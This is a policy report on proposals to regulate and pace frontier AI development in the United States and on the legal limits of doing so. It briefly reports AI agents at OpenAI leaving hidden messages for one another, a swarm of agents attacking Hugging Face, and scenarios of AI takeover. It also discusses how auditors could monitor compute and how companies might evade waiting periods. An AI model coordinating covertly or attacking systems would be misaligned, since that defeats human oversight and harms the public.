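The regulator could refuse a licence before the developer had spent money on training. But the system would burden many operators who cannot build a frontier model. About 100 of the best AI chips of 2024 would reach the threshold for a compute licence. Running at full speed for a year, they would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the amount that requires a developer to notify the EU of a training run.

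OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint proposes much less. It would make testing mandatory but would not let officials veto a model. A developer could still release a model that tested badly, although that would be hard to defend in court if someone was later hurt.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a stricter framework published the same month, would let the government block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would review developers' tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and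 automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei explained that Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. An early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Claude Mythos Preview changed his mind, and he now wanted regulators to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with technical tests before release and the power to reverse a release that proved unsafe.

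Several bills in Congress would also regulate frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department would then advise Congress on permanent rules. Developers would not need a good test result to deploy their systems.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require AI developers to disclose more about how they use their models internally. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, a developer would have to explain publicly how it uses risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model internally, send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These duties resemble those in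 recent state laws, but the bill covers much more than disclosure.

IFP also describes the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, which would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The AI Kill Switch Act, as its title suggests, concerns the ability to shut down an AI system. California's SB 1047 would also have required that ability.

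None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | What it controls | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | Large data centres, training and major new applications | A regulator, in advance |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment | Nobody, once the developer has taken part in the programme |
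| OpenAI's blueprint | Testing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's June framework | Release | The government, after an independent evaluation |
| Amodei's November principles | Training, internal use and release | The government, through a defined procedure |

### Amodei's five principles

Between June and November, Amodei went from proposing controls on releases to proposing controls on work inside companies as well. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

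On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
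3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would check that its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

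The government could stop releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but only through a well-defined administrative process. The Commerce Department had no such process when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

The principles would leave victims free to sue. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the safety law. This is harsher in one respect than Scherer's scheme, which gave certified companies some protection, but milder than the strict liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, under which a careful company could still have to pay.

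Embedded evaluators are central to checking compliance. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An outsider who receives a quarterly report can learn only what the company chose to include, whereas an evaluator inside the company could notice a problem like the messages OpenAI's agents left for one another. This would depend on having enough people. OpenAI's own staff saw some of those messages in late May, but the attack still happened in July.

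### How a waiting period would work

By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They feared that AI systems would improve one another faster than people could find and correct mistakes. The evidence on speed was mixed. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast had over 99 percent of AI research tasks automated by 2032. As of August, independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in what models could do.

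Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case of automated research, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to forbid all automated research. Companies have used AI for years to clean data and make chips run more efficiently. A waiting period would give people time to study each new model before it helps to make the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the devices that slow a nuclear reaction.

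His rule would restrict the use of a new model for research but not its sale, so customers could get it before the company's own researchers did. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, counts this as an advantage of such rules because the public would see new abilities before companies used them to build stronger models.

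Someone would have to check when the wait began and whether the company respected it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed a procedure:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of those exact weights, and sends the hash to an auditor. This starts the clock.
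3. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, the company may test the checkpoint for safety or continue training it. It may not use it internally for anything else.
4. If the company claims that a model is too weak for the rule to apply and turns out to be wrong, it pays a penalty.
5. In an emergency, the auditor may release one checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as fighting a harmful model that is already loose.

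The fingerprint shows that a particular set of weights existed by a certain date, but not what the company did with them. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor also needs a reliable account of how the company uses its computers. Otherwise the company could run the new model for research on unmonitored machines.

The proposals also differ in what they treat as restricted research. Annawang's version blocks all internal use except safety testing, which gives the auditor a fairly clear line to enforce. Amodei's version blocks only work that improves the abilities of future models. That line is less clear, because a company could run an experiment for safety reasons and learn something that makes its next model more capable.

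### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 120 days and would normally use each one for research immediately. A waiting period makes its researchers keep using the older model for part of each cycle. In the last column, each new model is assumed to let them work 20 percent faster than the old one.

| Waiting period | Share of each cycle on the older model | Research lost per cycle |
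|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 2% |
| 60 days | 50% | 8% |
| 90 days | 75% | 12.5% |

The loss is much smaller than the share of the cycle spent waiting, because the researchers keep working with the old model. With a 60-day wait, they work at the old speed for half the cycle and 20 percent faster for the other half. On average, they work 10 percent faster than with the old model alone, instead of 20 percent faster.

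The 20 percent figure is invented, and the example leaves out several things. Some research depends on experiments that take weeks no matter which model designed them. Small losses also add up over several generations of models, since a late model delays the next one. But a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements and arguing that none was significant enough to trigger it.

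The biggest omission here is that development may speed up. If the same company began to finish a model every 30 days, a 14-day wait would cover almost half of each cycle, and a 60-day wait would keep research constantly two models behind. A fixed wait therefore restrains fast progress more than slow progress. People who doubt that AI will accelerate should find the rule easier to accept for this reason, because on their own forecast it would restrain research only slightly.

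Two estimates of the effect rely on the AI Futures Project's more realistic model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Lifland expects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days.

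Gould and Bostock compare their figure with Amodei's hope, in September, of gaining "even an extra year or two". A 60-day wait falls well short of that. Amodei would allow an agency to lengthen the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which in the example would keep researchers two or three models behind.

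### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait, though no law requires it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

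Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wants the time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

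Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one stage while its other research continues, so when training starts in January it can use whatever the company has learned in the meantime.

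Both assessments can be right. Anthropic may lose customers and reputation in six weeks even if those weeks hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also measures only delay. If Anthropic uses the time to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the benefit could be much larger than a delay of two or three days suggests.

The 14-day wait scores better. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of most office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement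 from a critical level of ability, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car.

Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. He doubts that a domestic slowdown alone could make the risk very small.

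### Rules on how companies use their computing power

Instead of limiting which models researchers may use, a law could limit how much computing power they get. The AI Futures Project described four options for the US government and suggested working through them roughly in order, though choosing only one of the middle two:

| Option | The rule | How officials would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | A company spends all its compute on serving outside customers | Auditors confirm that no compute goes to training |
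| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research | Auditors trace how the company uses its compute and confirm that it publishes the safety work |
| Older models only | A company uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors examine what newer models are doing |
| Risk limit | A company keeps its estimated risk below a set level | Several outside assessors estimate the risk, and officials average their results |

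The publication rule in the second option spares auditors from having to decide whether each experiment counts as safety research. If a company uses its safety allocation to make its models more capable, it has to publish the results, so its competitors benefit from work it paid for. But researchers may avoid using the company's best methods because they could have to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a requirement of about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

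The customer share has a loophole too. An outside firm could use a model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. To close this loophole, the developer would have to promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on what its customers do.

In November the group simplified its proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would first require companies to publish audited reports on how they use their compute, then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In one illustration, that share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year. That is much longer than the delays forecast for a 60-day wait, but they think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent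 AI from taking control.

A cap could also do more economic harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take compute for safety research either from customers or from research that makes models more capable. Slowing capability research gives safety work more time but makes everyone wait longer for better services. If those later services are valuable enough, taking the compute from customers does less harm.

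In Gan's main case, moving a large amount of compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14. Cutting capabilities research as well would lower either result by at most one more percentage point. These findings conflict with Larsen and Dean's plan, which would give customers more compute and researchers less. The disagreement depends heavily on how much safety research achieves per unit of compute, which nobody has measured well. Gan assumed the starting probabilities, so the results are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

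According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a Californian senator introduced SB 27 in December 2026, a bill that would combine a compute cap with a waiting period.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

IFP prefers to prepare restrictions now and use them only if the danger becomes clearer. CAISI, the federal testing body, would work with companies and outside experts on thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. These would come with if-then commitments, which set out in advance the response if a model or a company's research passed a threshold.

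The response would be to move people and compute away from the dangerous research, for example to safety work, to defences against cyberattacks and disease, or to helping more people use existing AI. IFP does not think automated research currently justifies such a response, and it does not ask companies to commit to a particular set of guidelines. It sees the main value in planning before a crisis, partly because frightened politicians might otherwise choose something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

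CAISI would check the thresholds by testing models and placing staff inside companies. IFP would expand CAISI to 184 people and wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules within the United States. An agreement with China would need better technology, because each side would have to confirm what the other's data centres were doing. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build this technology, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

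IFP has not said where the thresholds should be, so no one can judge how strict its system would be. The system also relies on someone measuring the danger in time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares similar plans to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Even if the danger is measured correctly, the restrictions may work less well than expected. For example, a company's research could already have spread through theft before any of its own models crossed a threshold.

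### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found four ways in which frontier AI is poorly suited to approval regulation.

A regulator would have difficulty defining what it was approving, because a developer can train a model further or connect it to new tools after the tests, whereas a drug is a fixed substance. A drug trial can count how often patients get sick, but nobody has a full list of the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone a probability for each. Harm can also spread from one user to many other people, and responsibility is divided among the companies that build, adapt and run a model.

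Supporters of licensing have reasonable answers to some of these objections. A fingerprint like the one annawang describes identifies an exact version of a model, although it does not show how much a later change matters. ControlAI's three licences would cover different companies in the chain. AI can endanger people who never chose to use it, which is a reason to control it more strictly than a drug.

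These proposals do not yet deal well with uncertainty about whether a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart had already warned that developers could not justify many of the assumptions behind their safety tests, and Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a sufficiently powerful model is safe. Regulators under pressure might approve dangerous models anyway, and companies could then use the official approval to deflect blame. Lifland accepts that contested judgements are unavoidable for now but still supports a government veto, because he trusts companies even less than government to weigh their own profits against public risk.

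The AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit would allow each company about a 1 percent chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can defend the aviation limit with decades of data on aircraft, but AI assessors would have to rely on forecasts of an event that has never happened.

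Waiting periods and compute caps avoid this difficulty because an auditor only has to count days or chips, not decide whether a model is safe. But they slow safe and dangerous work alike. They also do nothing about a model that is still dangerous when the wait ends, which is why Amodei proposes a veto as well.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work, but recommended that regulators first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve the tests. Amodei took a similar approach by starting with transparency. He now thinks the time for that stage has passed, but his evidence is mainly that the dangers have grown, which doesn't show that the tests are now adequate.

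### Regulatory capture and fixed costs

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

A large company might welcome a burdensome safety law because the fixed costs of complying would hurt smaller rivals more. A company needs lawyers, evaluators and security staff to comply, and even a small one needs many of them. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that earned $50 billion.

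Anthropic's framework exempts companies that neither earn $500 million from AI nor spend $1 billion on developing it, so a typical start-up would pay nothing directly. But a fast-growing challenger would face the full cost soon after it crossed either threshold, just as it began to compete with the largest companies. ControlAI's compute licence would affect small operators much more, because anyone with about 100 chips would need one.

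A compute cap takes the same percentage from every company it covers, so larger companies give up more compute. It also leaves officials little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that a corrupt government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, but could not easily do that with a cap that applied equally to everyone. A veto over releases is easier to abuse, so Amodei's framework includes protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

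Sacks's accusation is also about motive, which is difficult to prove or disprove. Anthropic gains if a law makes its competitors adopt practices it already has. But the 14-day wait and the delayed training run currently slow only Anthropic, so they make little sense as a way to gain an advantage unless it expects a law to follow. Such a law does not look likely soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside his company.

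Sacks and Westover both worry about regulatory capture, but Sacks fears rules so demanding that only large companies can survive them, while Westover fears that large companies will persuade regulators to adopt rules too weak to stop anyone. One law could cause both problems if it required expensive paperwork but regulators never refused a license.

### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, asks who should decide how fast AI develops. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic alone judges which models advance the frontier, how long the wait lasts and whether January is late enough. It can end the experiment whenever it likes. People who would bear the consequences of a mistake have no part in these decisions.

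Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and his November principles would give the government the final decision on dangerous models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. IFP goes further and argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a large shift of resources away from AI research.

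The public does not automatically gain a say in a decision when the government takes it over. The framework that the White House completed in August 2026 is secret, and the companies it covers know more about it than voters do. Most of the proposals also leave crucial choices to specialists. An agency could lengthen Amodei's waiting period without a new vote, and CAISI would draft IFP's thresholds with companies involved, though it would also take public comments.

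Congress could still make the main choices itself by writing the length of a wait or the size of a compute cap into the statute and requiring a public vote to change it. Voters would then have someone to hold responsible, but the rule would be slow to adjust in a field where a new model may arrive every few months. Opponents could still challenge the rule in court as unconstitutional.

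## Legal limits on restricting AI research in the United States

The US government could refuse to let a company train a model, refuse to let it release one, or forbid a scientist to publish a research result. Courts would probably be most willing to uphold the restriction on training and least willing to uphold the one on publishing, because the First Amendment protects speech far more strongly than business activity. The government could also lose a challenge to any of the three because Congress never gave it the power, or because it treated the company or scientist unfairly.

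### Prior restraint and licences

US courts allow prior restraints, which stop speech before publication, only in extreme cases. In 1971 the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers now commonly treat his words as the test for stopping a publication on national security grounds.

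A licensing rule, such as a city's permit requirement for marches, can also be a prior restraint, but courts accept licensing rules more readily. The rule must set clear standards, require quick decisions, let applicants go to court, and make the government justify a refusal. Courts may relax these requirements if the rule applies regardless of what people want to say and controls only when, where and how they say it.

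Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, used this difference to compare approval regulation with classification, under which the government would declare certain AI research secret. They think approval regulation is easier to defend because Congress can build the required safeguards into it. To stop a scientist from publishing classified research, the government would have to pass Stewart's much harder test. Classifying the work would not be enough, since the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspaper won the right to print them.

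The comparison holds only if a regulator can state clear standards, which is difficult when developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions behind their safety tests. A regulator that could not tell applicants what evidence it wanted, or that could delay decisions indefinitely, would lose most of the legal advantage.

### Refusing permission to train

A developer barred from training a model on a very large cluster of chips can still write the training code, publish it and argue about it in public. A compute threshold also applies regardless of what the finished model would output. If a court saw a speech issue at all, it would probably ask only whether the rule was substantially related to an important government interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify.

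Developers could reply that a language model exists to produce text, and that stopping one before it is built is like seizing a printing press. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium on its development would come close to the kind of prior restraint courts almost never allow. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that denied permission to train a model because of the opinions in its training data than against one based on the number of computing operations used.

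### Refusing permission to release

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them and teach them in universities. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine. Mark and Scher therefore compare the weights to object code. They say the appeals court in *Bernstein* declined to protect object code, but the court left that question open and later withdrew its ruling.

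Other cases give the government better support. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program online that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 2015 a federal trial court in Texas refused to suspend government restrictions on online files for 3D-printed guns.

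These rulings make the difference between algorithms and weights less important than Mark and Scher suggest. Weights have some claim to protection because scientists publish them so others can study how a model works. But the government can regulate what the weights do when someone loads them onto a computer. The same is true of a training program, which an engineer can both read as an explanation and run. A regulator therefore has a good chance of defending limits on releasing dangerous weights, even if a court decides that weights are speech.

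Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the text a model produces, because it is the speech of the person using the model and because that person's readers have a right to receive it. They do not expect courts to give the model rights of its own.

The regulator's reason for refusing to allow a model's release would matter. If it refuses because the model can break into computer networks by itself, the refusal mainly controls conduct. But if it refuses because the model explains how to make a pathogen, it is restricting speech because of its content, and the government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

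Mark and Scher believe the government could meet this standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching two designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States, which helps a regulator whose evidence concerns future harm. But the law in *Holder* covered only help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently. Blocking a model's release would keep it from everybody, including people with no harmful purpose.

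### Forbidding publication of a result

The main precedent for making private research secret is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It restricts all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified the data. The information is "born secret", meaning the restriction applies as soon as someone discovers it, even at a university and without government money. The 1954 version gave industry more access so that companies could develop nuclear power.

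Supporters of secrecy can cite a case from before the law existed. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Nobody can know how much the missing paper affected the German program, but the case shows that withholding a single measurement can matter.

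The law's most famous test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and a federal trial judge in Wisconsin temporarily forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody with any rights to protect. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article.

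*The Progressive* is weak authority for suppressing AI research. The ruling does not bind other courts, no appeals court reviewed it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The judge was also applying a federal law on a particular weapon whose effects were well known. A law on AI research would be much harder to draft, because a more efficient training method could help a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one. Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans on research, which courts would presume unconstitutional as prior restraints. They would limit classification to research that poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

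In September 2025 one could still write that AI had not demonstrated its power to destroy. The attack on Hugging Face has since given the government better evidence of danger, but the harm came from running a model, not from publishing a paper. That evidence would help a regulator defend limits on training or testing more than limits on publishing results.

The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are a better candidate for secrecy, since a published method might expose private data. But federal agencies had announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, so a judge would probably have asked how publication could meet Stewart's test. The companies agreed to withhold their methods, so no court had to decide the question.

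### Authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect especially clear wording when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide shift away from coal. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

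Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier models would count as a major question. No federal agency has clear authority to do it. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can write standards but cannot punish a company that ignores them. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by a legal research organisation, similarly concludes that full licensing would need new legislation. Existing laws offer narrower powers:

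| Existing power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: orders | The president can put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Presidents have used it to increase production, not to prevent it |
| Defense Production Act: information | The government can demand information from companies | It does not let officials refuse permission |
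| Defense Production Act: agreements | The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust suits | Companies must choose to take part |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president can block or prohibit transactions to deal with a foreign threat | The property involved must have a foreign interest |
| Export regulations | Officials can require a licence to send technology abroad or show it to foreigners at home | They generally do not cover software that is already public |

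President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act's power to collect information to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests. Nobody had challenged the reporting requirement in court by the time President Trump revoked the order. Lawyers disagree about how legally secure it was. LawAI doubts the published arguments against it, while Mark and Scher think the act is too risky a foundation for regulating AI.

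In theory, the president could use the act to stop training by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions. LawAI says this would be more aggressive than any past use of the act, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act's production powers ran only to September 2025, so a president would also need a later extension.

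A president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after declaring a national emergency, so it might seem a quicker route. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, after President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the law lists nine kinds of action, including to "regulate" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. Congress normally uses separate, explicit words when it lets a president tax.

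Only three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, and they rejected the government's argument that it should not apply to emergency laws. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. The decision is therefore a weaker precedent against controls on AI than it first appears. A tariff is a tax, whereas a ban on exporting a model would be the kind of action the law lists. The Court also declined to define the limits of the president's power over imports.

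IEEPA's own conditions would restrict an AI order more. The threat must come mainly from outside the United States, and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A president could plausibly use IEEPA to stop an American company from selling model weights to a buyer linked to China's military. It would be hard to justify using it to stop the same company from training a model for American customers on the grounds that the model might escape the company's control. The government might argue that the company had foreign investors or that foreign spies wanted the weights, but the danger itself would originate in the United States. The law also largely exempts publications, so it would do little to keep a paper secret.

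In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export regulations to restrict two models that Anthropic kept on its own servers. But a company that had already put its model's weights online for anyone to download could argue that the regulations no longer covered those weights, even though nobody can recall them.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property without due process. Due process normally means telling the person about the case against them, hearing their side and having someone impartial decide. Courts decide how much of this the government must provide by weighing how important the person's interest is, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would burden the government.

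Due process requires a hearing only when the government would deprive someone of liberty or property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a public university did not renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because nothing had promised him a second year. A developer applying for its first licence could also have no right to a hearing if the law left the decision to the regulator's discretion. If the law required the regulator to license every developer that met certain conditions, a developer that met them would have a much better claim.

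Giving officials wide discretion over licenses leaves a refused applicant with fewer rights under *Roth*, but it makes the licensing rule harder to defend if a court decides that the rule restricts speech. Clear conditions solve the speech problem but give applicants more grounds to sue. They are still the better choice, because a developer also needs clear conditions to know what it has to prove.

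Mark and Scher want the law to state exactly when an entitlement begins, because a company may spend heavily on staff, data and design before it asks to start training. They also suggest licences that expire unless the regulator renews them. A developer would then know that its permission lasted for a fixed period and might not be renewed.

A company that already holds a licence has stronger protection. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing. In 1908, the Court let Chicago seize food it believed to be rotten and leave the owner to sue afterwards. A regulator could probably suspend a licence immediately if a model was attacking computers, as long as the company got a prompt hearing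 afterwards.

Ordinary administrative law adds some protection even for applicants who have no legal right to what they are applying for. Agencies must usually give brief reasons for a refusal, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores the evidence. A developer that believes officials have singled it out can also claim unequal treatment, but it must show that they had no rational basis for treating it differently. Congress has exempted export controls from most of these duties, so officials who use those controls can act faster and explain less.

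### How long a rule takes

Even with clear authority, an agency normally needs many months to write a binding rule. Mark and Scher describe the main steps:

1. The agency drafts the rule, and the White House budget office reviews it for up to 90 days.
2. The public has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule.
3. The agency responds to the comments and writes a final version.
4. The budget office reviews the final version for up to another 90 days.

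If the reviews take the full time allowed, the process lasts at least 210 days, not counting the agency's time to write drafts and read comments. An agency that wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Preparing that request can take 208 days, and the Office of Management and Budget may then take another 60 to review it.

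Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 two months later. If an agency had finished drafting a rule on the day of the first announcement, completing the rule could still have taken until November. Passing a new law first would add time. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposals estimated four to six years from the start of a bill to an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after disasters. Either timeline is possible, probably depending on whether a disaster comes first.

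Agencies can skip public comment when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. A 2012 federal audit found that they issued at least a third of rules without public comment. But skipping comment makes a rule easier to challenge in court. In 2022 a federal judge struck down a requirement to wear masks on public transport, partly because the health agency had not justified skipping the comment period.

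Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from both public comment and White House review. That would save months, but public comments let outsiders point out technical mistakes before a rule takes effect. Congress could also avoid some of the delay by writing the main numbers into the law itself.

### Lawsuits over slowing down and over carrying on

A company can slow its own research without permission from Congress, but companies that agree to slow their research together risk violating antitrust law. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and customers can sue over them.

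On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They say the companies made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

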